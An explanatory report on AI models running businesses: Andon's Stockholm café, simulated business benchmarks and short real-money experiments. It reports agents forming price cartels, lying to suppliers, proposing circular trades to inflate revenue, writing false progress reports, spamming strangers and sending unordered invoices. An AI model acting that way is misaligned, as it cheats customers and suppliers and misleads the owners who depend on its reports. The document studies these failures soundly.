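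Hanna Petersson, who works at Andon, blamed the limited amount of text that the model can process at once. When an old order drops out of that text, Mona no longer takes it into account, which could explain why it might buy napkins twice. The limit does not explain the eggs, which Mona ordered because it had not checked the menu against the kitchen's equipment. A stock database would help with the napkins, as one did in Anthropic's shop, but someone would also have to tell Mona what the kitchen can cook.

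By June, Andon had replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to compare how the two ran the café. Grzelczak found the new version much stricter. It checked supplies down to the box and asked why a table had not ordered cinnamon buns. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) describes a visit when most of the menu was unavailable and there were no cinnamon buns because Mona hadn't ordered any. Mona had also booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff, and arranged a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, when the driver had no way to get in.

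### Fewer than ten purchases a day

Newsbeast reports that the café had 50 to 80 customers a day in its first week. In May, AP (2026) reported sales of more than $5,700 since mid-April. That is roughly $250 a day, or $3 to $5 per customer if the café kept drawing as many people as in its first week. At an assumed $20 an hour, a barista working eight hours costs $160. That leaves about $90 a day for ingredients, rent and computing, so the café probably lost money even in its busy early weeks.

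At that point Mona had less than $5,000 left of a $21,000 budget. Andon hoped that much of the spending was on one-off costs of opening the café. But in June a screen in the café showed that only 18,486 kronor remained of a starting 300,000 (about $28,000), a loss of almost 94%. (The reports don't explain why the starting sum differs from AP's.) If that loss includes the $13,000 deposit, the landlord may eventually return up to half of the money. The rest is still a lot for a small café to lose in three months.

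On the day of Nextgov/FCW's visit, Mona lost 715 kronor before lunch. Even if Mona had lost only that much each day, the remaining money would have run out in 26 days. The café was still open in November, so someone, presumably Andon, must have put in more.

By then most of the customers had gone. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café records fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days the AI model costs as much as the café takes in, or more. Even without wages or rent, the café would at best break even on those days.

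The café's main problem is a lack of customers, and its computing bill is probably not very high. Ten purchases a day at $5 each bring in $50, so a computing bill of $50 a day would be enough to produce Tuutti's result. The same bill would take a fifth of the revenue at 50 purchases a day and a tenth at 100, if the extra customers added little work for the model.

The decline may have happened partly because the first customers came to see an AI manager, which Euronews described as the appeal for many of them. One visit can satisfy that curiosity. Luna similarly wrote that novelty would bring people to its own shop once but would not sustain a three-year lease. Regular café customers come back for the coffee and the food, and Mona often didn't have the food. It's impossible to say how much of the decline was Mona's fault, since a human manager might also have struggled on the same street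 and nobody ran a similar café for comparison.

### What Andon's people still did

Petersson told Fortune that the businesses have no human "decision-makers". This describes most daily decisions fairly well, but people at Andon made several of the largest ones. They chose the cities and the kinds of business, provided the capital and set the goal. In San Francisco they signed the lease, obtained the permits, became the legal employer and eventually asked Luna to reconsider the worker who was always late. In its own post, Luna distinguishes between matters it decides alone and those it takes to "the Board", presumably the founders. Luna told Sherwood News that Andon also ran all its computing and maintained the databases and other software it relied on.

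In Stockholm, an Andon employee who lives nearby looks after the till and the technical equipment. She rarely visits, because Mona is meant to manage without her. Even five hours of such help a week, at $30 an hour, would cost about $650 a month, which is small compared with the San Francisco shop's rent. But neither business could have opened without some of this help.

Sweden's BankID, for example, is an electronic identity that Swedish banks issue to individuals, who use it to log in to official websites and sign contracts online. Mona cannot get one because it isn't a person. When a website accepts only BankID, Mona has to find another supplier or office that will deal with it by email, or ask a person to sign. This limits its choice of suppliers and takes up staff time. If the wholesalers that accept email charged 5% more, a café buying $2,000 worth of goods a month would pay an extra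 $100.

A more capable model would have the same problem, and so would the kind of company Bayern describes. The law might allow such a company to sign a contract, but it has no member or employee with a BankID to sign it online. It could pay an accountant to sign on its behalf, as Bayern suggests keeping a lawyer on retainer for lawsuits. The fee might be modest, but the company would then depend on a person who could refuse to sign.

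## Simulated businesses and how well they predict real ones

Researchers use simulated businesses as benchmarks, which are standard tests for scoring and comparing AI models. They can repeat the same simulated year as often as they like with a different model in charge, whereas Andon cannot rerun the first summer of its Stockholm café under a better manager. A simulated bankruptcy also costs them only the computing. Pan, Lian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Business Arena* that a live business is an unsuitable first test, because an agent's mistakes can waste real capital, mislead customers or break the law, and because the market changes between trials.

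### A year with one vending machine

The best-known of these tests is Andon's original Vending-Bench, released in early 2025, which gave an agent $500 and a virtual vending machine. According to The Decoder, a run took about 2,000 interactions and five to ten hours, and another AI model, GPT-4o, wrote the suppliers' replies. Andon concluded that AI systems could order stock or set a price but lacked the long-term coherence to manage a business consistently for months.

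The successor covers a full year and has tougher suppliers. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes how it works:

1. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine's location. If it misses the fee for more than ten days in a row, the run ends early.
2. It searches the internet for wholesalers and orders from them by email. Some quote unreasonable prices or try to switch the goods, and even honest ones bargain hard.
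3. The goods arrive at a storage room, sometimes late. The agent uses software tools to move them to the machine.
4. A demand model works out each day's sales from the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week.
5. Card payments reach the bank within a day, while the agent has to collect cash from the machine. Unhappy customers may write to demand refunds.
6. At the end of the year, the agent's score is its bank balance.

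The demand model makes pricing a problem the agent has to solve. Suppose a can of cola costs the agent $1 and sells 10 a day at $2, and raising the price by 10% cuts those sales by 15%, while raising it by 20% cuts them by 30%. At $2 the daily profit is $10. At $2.20 the machine sells 8.5 cans a day and makes $10.20, and at $2.40 it sells 7 and makes $9.80. The agent doesn't know how sales will respond to price, so it has to try several prices to find the best one, and hot or cold weather also changes sales during that time.

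A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The agent gets tools for notes and reminders, which it needs to keep track of details such as what a supplier promised months earlier.

### What the top scores are worth

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest average balance on Vending-Bench, $15,515, or 31 times its starting cash. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts GPT-6 Sol second at $14,428, followed by Claude Opus 5 at $11,182. These are averages of five or six runs, so small gaps are weak evidence that one model is better than another. For example, Opus 5 is $245 ahead of the older Opus 4.7, but its average has a margin of error of about $2,100 either way.

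The multiple of 31 is a poor measure of the business because the $500 starting balance is arbitrary. If Andon had given Astra $1,000, the machine would probably have sold about as much, and the multiple would have dropped to about 16. The profit left after the costs a real owner would pay is a more useful figure. Andon publishes what each model's developer would charge for the computing. That charge is small compared with the balances, so the profit changes little whether or not the simulated accounts already include some of it.

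The table also allows for an hour of human help a day. In the simulation, a software command moves stock from the storage room to the machine, but in San Francisco somebody would have to carry the boxes across the city. At $30 an hour, this help would cost $10,950 a year. The last column assumes the simulated balance does not already include this cost.

| Model | Final balance | Computing | Profit after computing | Profit after an hour of help a day |
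|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $810 | $14,205 | $3,255 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $104 | $13,824 | $2,874 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $476 | $8,259 | −$2,691 |

After computing costs, GPT-6 Sol earns almost as much as Astra. Both would still make a small profit after paying a helper, but too little to employ anyone for an hour and a half a day. Real machines have sold far less. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) gives total sales of just over $14,000 for seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Older models ran those machines, so the gap is partly due to progress in AI.

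According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the simulated year, four times the balance of Astra, the best AI manager. No person seems to have earned that much. Andon also fitted a straight line to the best scores over time, and it rises by $822 a month. At that rate, AI models would need almost five more years to reach $63,000, but two years of results are a weak basis for such a forecast.

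### Clients and suppliers who cheat

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on a business that sells its employees' time. The agent gets $200,000 and a fixed staff for one simulated year. While a vending machine's manager mostly buys stock and sets prices, this agent chooses contracts from a marketplace, assigns employees to them and pays monthly wages. Each completed contract raises the pay of the employees who worked on it, so the wage bill keeps growing. Missing a deadline costs 35% of the contract's advertised price.

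About a third of the clients are dishonest. After the agent accepts one of their contracts, the simulation adds work until the deadline is nearly impossible to meet. These clients also pay well, so the agent cannot identify them by price and has to notice that their jobs keep failing. That is difficult because the model has access only to its last 20 turns and whatever it has written in a notebook. If it accepts a $20,000 contract from such a client and misses the deadline, it pays a $7,000 penalty and has also paid staff for work that earned nothing. If it doesn't record the client's name, it may accept the same client's next offer a month later.

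Dishonest clients caused 47% of the bankruptcies. Half of the models took contracts from these clients more often than an agent choosing at random would. When a model keeps working for an honest client, trust builds up and the work on each contract falls by as much as half, so the same staff can finish up to twice as many. The best models concentrated on one or two clients early in the year.

Only three of the 12 models consistently finished with more than $200,000. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an average of $1.27 million. GLM-5, a Chinese model, averaged $1.21 million at one eleventh of the computing cost. Use of the notebook was the strongest predictor of success.

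In *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent gets a merchant account on a simulated Chinese marketplace, ¥100,000 and a year to run up to four online shops. It has to research the market, bargain with suppliers, ship orders and handle returns. The 6,886 products and 576 suppliers come from data on Alibaba's shopping sites, and roughly a quarter of the suppliers turn fraudulent in the simulation.

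GPT-5.6 Sol ended with an average of ¥1,431,425, about 14 times its starting money and the most of the 18 models tested, but it ranked 16th at avoiding fraud. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first at both bargaining and avoiding fraud but made only a middling profit. So in this market, an agent that sells enough can lose money to fraud and still make a large profit. A small business might fail before its sales make up for such a loss. If a shop with ¥100,000 pays ¥60,000 for a first order that never arrives, it has only ¥40,000 left to buy stock and earn the money back. Four of the 18 models went bankrupt in some of their runs.

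Most of the researchers work at Alibaba, and the company's own model ranked first among those whose weights anyone can download. One safeguard against flattering results is that fixed rules determine what customers buy and which prices suppliers accept. An AI model only puts the supplier's decision into words. In Vending-Bench, AI models play the suppliers. Fan and colleagues criticise this because it makes the results depend more on luck and lets an agent manipulate the suppliers.

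### Models that lose to fixed rules

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) simulates a software company that, unlike those two businesses, has to find its first customer. The company, NovaMind, starts with $1 million, and the simulation lasts 500 days. The agent sets subscription prices, pays for advertising and research, buys server capacity and negotiates with large clients. The simulator contains 26 groups of customers, and each customer subscribes only if the product is good enough for its price. The agent can't see what customers would pay and has to infer it from sales records, cancellations and complaints on social media.

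In simplified form, the number of new prospects in each group depends on:

new prospects = reputation × room left in the market × season × social media reaction × surge in demand × (advertising + influence of other groups)

Because the factors multiply, a mistake in one part of the company makes another part less effective. Suppose $10,000 of advertising brings in 200 prospects at $50 each. If slow customer support halves the company's reputation, the same advertising brings in 100 prospects at $100 each. An agent that looks only at the advertising figures might attribute the drop to the advertisements.

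Most models went bankrupt before the end. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished with more than $1 million in their best runs, but none of them made a profit consistently. A program that follows fixed rules and uses no AI model did better than all of them.

Chen and colleagues also report that Opus 4.8 won many customers early on, became passive once it had plenty of cash, and had no customers partway through the simulation. Fable 5 kept a smaller number of customers throughout. If a test is scored on final cash, a company that has stopped selling can still score well as long as its money lasts until the final day.

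Agents also did worse than fixed programs in Business Arena. Pan and colleagues, most of whom work for another team at Alibaba, simulate a shop that buys goods from suppliers and sells them to businesses abroad. The agent must get permits, pay tariffs and shipping, buy advertising and answer buyers' questions while competitors change their prices. The 15 models finished with average net worths between $20,856 and $188,488. The strongest more than doubled their capital, but 51% of all runs lost money, and only four models finished every run with at least their starting capital.

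The best strategy designed by human experts earned more than twice as much as the best model's average. It is a program that estimates demand and profit for each product, updates the estimates after every sale, and uses them to decide prices, advertising and new orders. The program had no access to hidden information, so the result shows that the models missed profits they had enough information to make. It doesn't show that a fixed program could run a real trading company, because the designers knew what sort of market they were writing for, and a person opening a real shop doesn't. The result also fits what happened in Anthropic's office shop, where a simple checklist helped more than a second AI agent. A model that wrote such a program and followed it might close much of the gap, and the strongest agents in CEO-Bench already write code to forecast their cash and cancellations.

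### Price cartels and circular trades

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email one another. They can compete for customers by cutting prices or agree not to. Suppose two agents each buy water at $1 a bottle and sell 20 bottles a day at $1.50, for a daily profit of $10 each. If both raise the price to $3 and still sell 12 bottles a day each, each agent's daily profit rises to $24.

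Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel, and the price of water rose to $3, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. It also steered its rivals towards expensive suppliers and sold them chocolate bars at a large markup when they were desperate for stock.

Collusion fell, rose and then fell again in later Claude models. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported fewer cartels and lower scores. The next model, Fable 5, reversed this. It formed cartels in nine of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations, compared with four of 12 for Opus 4.8, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). It called price-fixing unethical and illegal, then proposed it as "market stabilization". Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. It also broke 11 truces, according to TechRepublic's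 *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, considered collusion about 30 times and rejected it every time.

The OpenAI models are evidence that honest agents don't have to make less money, although the more honest Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, which might suggest that they do. Astra has the highest score, and Andon says it never lied. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds and still beat Opus 5, which paid $8.54 over six games. However, the simulation doesn't seem to penalize cheating. GPT-6 Sol, now in second place, lies to suppliers, keeps goods it was never charged for and sells stock it had promised to withdraw.

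In the Arena games with Opus 5, agents could report problems to a manager, but they received only an automatic message that the report "may or may not be acted upon". Real price-fixing can lead to fines and lawsuits, and customers who are refused a refund can ask their bank to reverse the payment. If the simulated accounts leave out those costs, they overstate how much a business gains from fixing prices or refusing refunds.

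Agents can also mislead the people who read their accounts. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Sakana AI and the auditing firm KPMG AZSA, simulates a coffee trade with two farmers, two roasters and two retailers, all run by AI agents. Each business starts with $7,000 in cash and tries to earn as much net income as possible in 90 days. In the main test, the model under study runs one roaster, and copies of Claude Sonnet 5.5 run the other five businesses.

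Of the eight models tested, Sonnet 5.5 earned the most, averaging $15,925, followed by GPT-6 Astra with $14,369. Both charged higher prices than other models, and Sonnet also paid much less for its beans. Three models earned less than a simple rule-based roaster.

The researchers then gave both roasters a revenue target, which led some pairs of models to make circular trades. For example, roaster A sells 100 kilograms of coffee to roaster B for $4,000, and B sells the same amount back for $4,000. Each firm reports $4,000 more revenue, but neither has more money, and no coffee has reached consumers. Astra proposed trades like this. Sonnet 5.5 refused every one when it ran the rival roaster, while other models in that role often accepted.

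The experiment therefore shows that a revenue target can lead some agents to inflate their accounts. It is weaker evidence about profit targets, because a circular trade at equal prices adds revenue but no profit. Firms could still try to raise their profits by trading stock at inflated prices and valuing their holdings at those prices. Sugiura and colleagues removed most of that gain by ignoring two-way trades when they valued stock at the end of a run. An owner who pays or judges an agent by its results needs a similar rule, applied by someone other than the agent.

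### Which mistakes have faded

In the original Vending-Bench, the models' most obvious fault was losing track of the business. According to He et al., they repeated the same actions in loops, believed in events that had not happened and sent legal threats. The strongest models now keep using their tools at a steady rate throughout the simulated year. The improvement has sometimes been fast. Grok 4.3 ended with an average of $35, less than it started with, while Grok 4.7 ended with $10,537.

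A model that keeps working toward its goal doesn't necessarily learn from experience. Fan and colleagues examined 8,647 repeat purchases of the same item from the same honest supplier. Sixteen of the 18 models showed no clear sign of getting lower prices as the year went on. A human buyer would probably ask for a discount after ten orders.

AI agents still trust dishonest suppliers, though less than they used to. GPT-5.1 once paid a supplier that turned out to be out of business, and it bought cans of soda for $2.40 and energy drinks for $6. The current leaders in Vending-Bench 2 bargain persistently or look for a cheaper supplier. But that test mostly rewards an agent for noticing a bad price, and GPT-5.6 Sol's poor rank in E-Commerce Bench suggests that newer models can still miss other kinds of fraud.

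In YC-Bench (He et al., April 2026), some models accepted too many contracts at once and spread their employees so thinly that they missed deadlines. These results predate the current models, so they don't show whether the problem remains. Some models make the opposite mistake of doing too little. In CEO-Bench, Opus 4.7 soon began cutting its spending and protecting its cash, and weak models in Business Arena left their capital idle while the shop's daily costs continued.

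### What a simulation leaves out

The machine in Vending-Bench 2 stands on a street where customers walk past, so the agent spends nothing on finding them. If each snack earns $1.50 after the cost of the goods, Astra's balance represents about 10,000 sales, or 27 a day. An online shop with the same sales and margin would make nothing if it spent $1.50 on advertising for each purchase. If 2% of clicks led to a purchase, the shop would reach that level of spending at only three cents a click.

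CEO-Bench and Business Arena charge for advertising, which makes them better guides on this point. But CEO-Bench uses an equation to calculate how many prospects the advertising brings in. The agent has to choose the right channels and customer groups, but people who have never heard of the company will reliably respond at some rate. In a real market, nobody might respond, as happened when the agents with wallets offered code reviews.

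The simulations also give the agent an identity. Fan and colleagues' agent starts with a merchant account, whereas a real marketplace or bank would normally ask which person or company was opening the account. Business Arena comes closest to testing this, since its agent must apply for permits and wait for approval. A capable agent can learn to apply early, but doing well in a simulation will not qualify it for a BankID.

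Simulated businesses also face milder manipulation than real ones can. Vending-Bench 2 has suppliers who overcharge and customers who want refunds, but the *Wall Street Journal* reporters at the real kiosk went further and forged a board vote. Futurism contrasts that kiosk's losses with Opus 4.6's simulated balance of about $8,000. Different models ran the two businesses, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference was due to the customers. A year-long simulation that included people paid to trick the agent could help measure their effect, but nobody seems to have published one.

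The agents may also be profiting from lies that would not work on real suppliers. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a can of soda but told a second supplier it was paying $1.00, and the second supplier matched that price. On 5,000 cans, the lie would save $1,750. A real wholesaler might ask to see an invoice or refuse to sell at a loss. Chen and colleagues similarly criticize Vending-Bench because a supplier played by an AI model can reward promises no real supplier would believe.

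Some agents detect that they are in a test, which makes their behavior harder to interpret. Fable 5 considered skipping a payment to a customer because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". It might treat real customers better, but it might treat them just as badly if it misidentified a real shop as a test.

Very high returns are a sign that a simulation is missing something. If an ordinary online shop could turn ¥100,000 into ¥1.4 million in a year, other sellers would copy it and cut their prices until most of the profit was gone. The table compares the best average results with the competition each agent faced. The multiples are only a rough guide, because the businesses and starting sums differ and CoffeeBench lasts only 90 days.

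| Simulation | Best average result as a multiple of starting cash | Rival sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | 31 | None |
| Vending-Bench Arena, September 2026 | 21 | Two other AI agents |
| E-Commerce Bench | 14 | Not among the listed influences on demand |
| CoffeeBench | About 3 | One other roaster |
| Business Arena | More than 2 | Competitors that change their prices |

The first two rows are the clearest to compare because the same models sell the same kinds of goods in both. GPT-6 Sol made $14,428 alone but $10,530 against Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, a fall of 27%. Grok's balance fell by a quarter and Opus 5.5's by an eighth. The competitive simulation had only three sellers, whereas a new online shop may compete with thousands.

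Andon's own businesses provide the closest thing to a direct test of whether simulated results predict real ones. GPT-5.5 turned $500 into an average of $7,524 in Vending-Bench 2. The same model took over the Stockholm café, which had lost most of its customers by November. The café is harder to run than the simulated business because it has rent, staff and cooking to manage. The simulated score showed that GPT-5.5 could keep track of stock and prices for a year, but it didn't measure whether customers in Stockholm would return.

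Poor results in a simulation are probably more informative than good ones. An agent that goes bankrupt when researchers supply its accounts and a steady flow of customers would be unlikely to survive without either. So the failures in CEO-Bench and Business Arena are probably stronger evidence that agents would struggle to run complex companies than Astra's $15,515 is that they could run simple ones. The failures apply only to the models tested, though, and Grok's scores show how quickly a new version can surpass an old result.

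## Online businesses that AI models started from nothing

An online business doesn't need a lease, clerk or kitchen, so it avoids most of what made Andon's shop and café so expensive. But it has no passers-by, so an agent that starts one has to find every customer itself.

In one early attempt, the journalist Evan Ratliff staffed a start-up called HurumoAI almost entirely with AI agents and told its story in his podcast *Shell Game*. The agents wrote false progress reports about work that nobody had done, and the company had no income as of May 2026. False reports are especially harmful in a company like this because one agent's report may be the only information the next agent has about the project.

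Some firms sell autonomous companies as a product. According to *NanoCorp*, an entry in the company directory of the start-up investor Y Combinator, a single prompt creates a company whose agent maximizes revenue and tries to avoid bankruptcy "with no human intervention". This describes who does the work, but even a company with no customers could fit that description. Experiments with published accounts are better evidence, and three appeared in the second half of 2026.

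### A day in charge of an existing app

In July 2026 Bottleneck Labs, which tests AI agents on real tasks, put OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in charge of a small business for 24 hours. Bottleneck Labs describes the result in *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*. The agent, called Saul, took over GutCheck, a simple iPhone app that was already in the App Store and had 61 users. Saul had its own computer, an email address, $250 in a bank account and $100 on a virtual card. Bottleneck Labs told it to grow the business as much as possible.

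Saul first checked the app's cash, revenue, users and subscriptions, found several things to improve in the code, and decided that finding customers mattered more than programming. It then spent most of the day looking for a way to reach them. It couldn't post on Reddit or on Product Hunt, a site where people present new products, and login errors kept it from advertising through Apple or Meta. Websites' bot checks caused much of the trouble.

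Saul emailed Jeffrey Roberts, who founded a support group for people with irritable bowel syndrome, and asked whether it could mention the app on the group's forum. Roberts agreed within a few hours, but a bot check stopped Saul from posting. Saul then asked Roberts to post for it, and he agreed. Few strangers would be so generous, so a business can't rely on this kind of help.

As the deadline approached, Saul became less scrupulous. It sent a lot of email to people who had signed up to test the app. It also arranged a $99.50 campaign on a user-testing service, in which 50 people would try the app and have an incentive to pay for it. The campaign would have raised revenue without making a profit, like the circular trades in the simulated coffee market, and Apple might also have taken a commission.

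Saul also changed the app's price six times in the final 12 hours, starting with a plan at $4.99 a year and ending by giving the app away. Few people had seen the app, so the price was hardly the problem. By the end, GutCheck had 66 users, five more than at the start, and no new revenue. Even if all five new users had paid $4.99, they would have covered only a quarter of the cost of the testers.

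### Two figures for one loss

Bottleneck Labs reported a loss of $447 in its headline, but Saul's balance fell by only $99.50, from $350.00 to $250.50. The testing campaign cost exactly that much, so Saul seems to have spent its money on nothing else. The drop in its balance doesn't account for the other $347.50 of the reported loss.

Computing is the most likely explanation for the $347.50. Saul's model read 320.7 million tokens (the fragments of words in which developers measure and price text), so the rate would be about $1.08 per million. In the company's next experiment, computing cost about $10 per million tokens. The lower rate might be because developers often charge much less when a model reads the same text again, as an agent does when it keeps rereading its own history. If computing does explain the $347.50, it cost three and a half times as much as everything Saul bought.

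Saul also lost three hours, an eighth of the run, because the web browser used up the computer's memory without Saul noticing and the machine eventually restarted. Paying for the testers was difficult too. The bank's system for issuing cards was faulty, which Bottleneck Labs admits it had not tested properly, and the login for the other card expired. Saul logged back in with the wrong email address and found an empty wallet. It tried a bank transfer but had no login details, and finally wrote to the testing service to ask how else it could pay. A person with a credit card would have finished in a minute, so a faster or cheaper model would not have saved much of this effort.

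### Seven agents with $300 each

In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven AI models started without an app or any users. Each received a computer, $300 in a bank account, an email address and an account with Stripe, a company that processes online payments. They were told to make as much money as they could in 72 hours, starting at once. The results appeared in September, but the experiment probably ran in August, because someone posted about one of the agents' services on 10 August.

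None of the agents' businesses earned any revenue. Grok 4.5, xAI's model, paid itself $5, which Bottleneck Labs rightly did not count. The agents' combined balance fell from $2,100.00 to $1,740.20, and computing cost roughly another $2,800.

| Seven agents together | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $0 |
| Purchases and other transactions | About $360 |
| Computing | About $2,800 |
| Loss | Nearly $3,200 |

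Computing made up almost nine-tenths of the costs, although nearly all the agents set themselves to sleep for most of the run. Muse, Meta's model, slept for more than 40 hours straight. Each agent cost an average of about $450 over the three days. An agent charging $49 for a service would have needed ten customers to cover that, before delivery costs and Stripe fees.

Paid advertisements appeared 76 times in total, and the businesses had 11 genuine visitors. That is too few visitors to show whether anybody wanted what the businesses were selling, so some of the seven ideas may have been good. If 4% of visitors to a good shop buy something, there is about a 64% chance that none of 11 visitors will.

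Instead, the agents sent 2,797 emails, or 254 for every genuine visitor to any of the seven businesses. Grok collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, and offered them a free résumé check and a paid rewrite. One job seeker complained publicly of getting about three emails a day.

Qwen 3.8, Alibaba's model, had a more promising start. It built a service called CodeProbe that checks public software projects for problems, and sent their owners free reports. In exchange for a free audit, one developer posted on X that the report was useful. But when Qwen reached the limit of its email account, it bought a subscription to another email service and sent 113 more messages before that service blocked it. Because Stripe emails every customer who receives an invoice, Qwen then sent 50 invoices, for between $49 and $599 each, to people who had not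 ordered anything.

Those invoices came to $12,350, and Grok sent another $81 worth after reaching its own email limit, for a total of $12,431. Qwen's reasoning raised the possibility that the invoices were too aggressive but concluded that they were a legitimate way to sell, since the recipients had already had a free audit. When Bottleneck Labs learned what the agents were doing, it stopped both of them and cancelled the invoices.

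A business that counted invoices as income would have reported very high income for the three days. The invoices averaged $247, so if two people had carelessly paid, the money would have covered Qwen's share of the costs. The business would also have owed those people refunds, and they would probably have complained to Stripe, which could have closed its account. In a company of the kind Bayern describes, nobody outside the software could have cancelled the invoices before someone paid.

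The instruction rewarded only money made within 72 hours, and several agents responded with spam. The results are therefore poor evidence that AI models cannot run an online business honestly and well, but better evidence of what an agent does when it can't find customers by ordinary means. Andon's experiment, three months later, ruled out the most obvious shortcut.

### Fifteen businesses on Pion

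On 5 December 2026 Andon Labs published the results of a test in which AI models chose their own business ideas and sold to real customers. Andon's *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench) lists the sales and losses of the 15 businesses. Most of the other details below come from *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), a small news site's article about the results.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. The businesses opened on 30 November and ran for 77 hours.

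They ran on Pion, the platform Andon uses for its own shop, café, vending machines and radio stations. According to iXBT.com's *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (2026), a Russian report on the platform's launch in September, a user only has to set a general direction. A supervising agent called Andonos keeps the other agents working towards it and reports to the user. Andon developed Pion internally for more than a year before offering it to people on a waiting list, and acknowledged that the projects running on it were losing money.

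For MMM-Bench, each business had a US bank account, a debit card, Stripe payments, web hosting, a browser and email. An agent could also start further agents to help it. As Faisal describes them, the rules were:

1. The business must not contact strangers to sell to them.
2. Customers must be able to get refunds easily.
3. The business must deliver within 24 hours.
4. It must sell something that customers could not get just by asking a chatbot.

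The ban on contacting strangers would have stopped Grok's emails to job seekers. It also meant that customers had to find the businesses themselves, and every buyer came through an ad on Google.

| Model | Business | Sales | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Santa Picked Up | 4 | $177 |
| | Tacky & Bright | 0 | $95 |
| | Translated by Tomorrow | 1 | $104 |
| | Same Day Funeral Programs | 2 | $503 |
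| | Rescheck Desk | 4 | $134 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Exhibit Volume | 0 | $18 |
| | Shack Atlas | 0 | $30 |
| | Jolly Take | 0 | $81 |
| | Gathered Portrait | 0 | $254 |
| | Nolan Drawing Office | 0 | $64 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Giltpost | 0 | $303 |
| | Pine & Crew | 0 | $130 |
| | Hearthwish | 0 | $273 |
| | DayRun Print | 0 | $311 |
| | ClearLoad | 1 | $265 |
| **Total** | | **12** | **$2,742** |

All 15 businesses lost money. Together they took in $825.91 and lost 18% of the $15,000 Andon gave them, not counting computing costs. An earlier version of Astra had the top score in Andon's simulated vending business, where it did not have to advertise.

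### Why the model that sold nothing came first

Andon ranks the models by average profit. Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89 per business, although it made no sales. Fable lost an average of $203 and Neon $256. An agent that spent none of its $1,000 would have ranked above all three.

Astra more or less understood this. It won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy," in Andon's words as quoted by Faisal. *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), from the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元, also reports Andon's remark that Astra based this conclusion more on pessimism than on data. Astra spent only $65 per business on advertising. It also applied the 24-hour rule so literally that it turned away business, including a Santa actor who was available in time.

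Astra advertised too little for its lack of sales to be strong evidence that its products were bad. Its five businesses spent about $325 in total on advertisements. If it had paid $2.60 per click and sold to 1.7% of the people who clicked, as Fable did, it would have made about two sales on average, with roughly a one in eight chance of making none. Astra also turned people away, which makes the comparison harder.

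Whether caution was the right choice depends on what the owner plans to do after the test. Suppose a $200 trial has a one-in-five chance of finding a product that earns $100 a month. The trial would bring in an average of $240 over a year, which makes it worth running, but only about $2 over 77 hours. An owner who plans to close the business on the fourth day should therefore prefer Astra's approach. An owner who plans to keep it open might well prefer Fable's, because Fable found several things that people would pay for.

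Fable made 11 of the 12 sales, and four of its five businesses made at least one. Higher spending alone doesn't explain this. Calculated as revenue plus losses, spending was about $1,711 across Fable's five businesses and $1,410 across Neon's, which made one sale, worth $128.

Fable also seems to have sold more than luck would explain. Five of the 15 businesses made a sale. If the models had been equally good, there would have been a less than 2% chance that at least four of those five belonged to Fable.

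The ranking by profit is less reliable. Same Day Funeral Programs accounts for half of Fable's total loss, and without it Fable's average loss would be about $128. Losses also varied a lot among Astra's businesses. Because each model had only five businesses, the $113 gap between Astra's and Fable's average losses has a standard error of about $88. Fable could easily come first if the experiment were repeated.

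### What a click could cost

Fable's 11 sales brought in $697.91, or about $63 each. Faisal reports that 1.7% of clicks on its advertisements ended in a purchase. Those two numbers determine the most that Fable could pay for a click without losing money:

highest affordable price per click = revenue per sale × conversion rate

Fable made a sale from 1.7% of clicks, or about one in every 59. Each sale brought in $63.45, so Fable could pay at most $1.08 per click ($63.45 × 0.017) before the clicks cost more than the sale brought in. At 4%, which Faisal gives as a typical rate for businesses run by people, it would have needed only 25 clicks per sale and could have paid up to $2.54 for each.

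Both limits leave out the cost of supplying the product. If delivery and payment fees came to $10 per sale, Fable would have $53.45 left for advertising, and the limits would fall to $0.91 and $2.14.

Neither source gives the price Fable paid per click, but its accounts imply an average of at most about $2.64. Eleven sales at a rate of 1.7% mean about 647 clicks, and Fable spent $1,711 in total. The true average is probably a little lower, since some of the money must have gone on web addresses and fees.

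At the typical human conversion rate of 4%, the same 647 clicks would have led to about 26 sales and $1,642 of revenue. That would have removed nearly all of the loss, but Fable's businesses would still have been $69 short of covering their spending, before the cost of supplying the 15 extra orders. They needed a conversion rate of about 4.2% to break even.

The averages also combine very different businesses. Fable's permit reports, which show builders' compliance with energy codes, brought in $316, and its funeral programmes $338. The remaining $44 or so came from the four sales by Santa Picked Up and the single translation.

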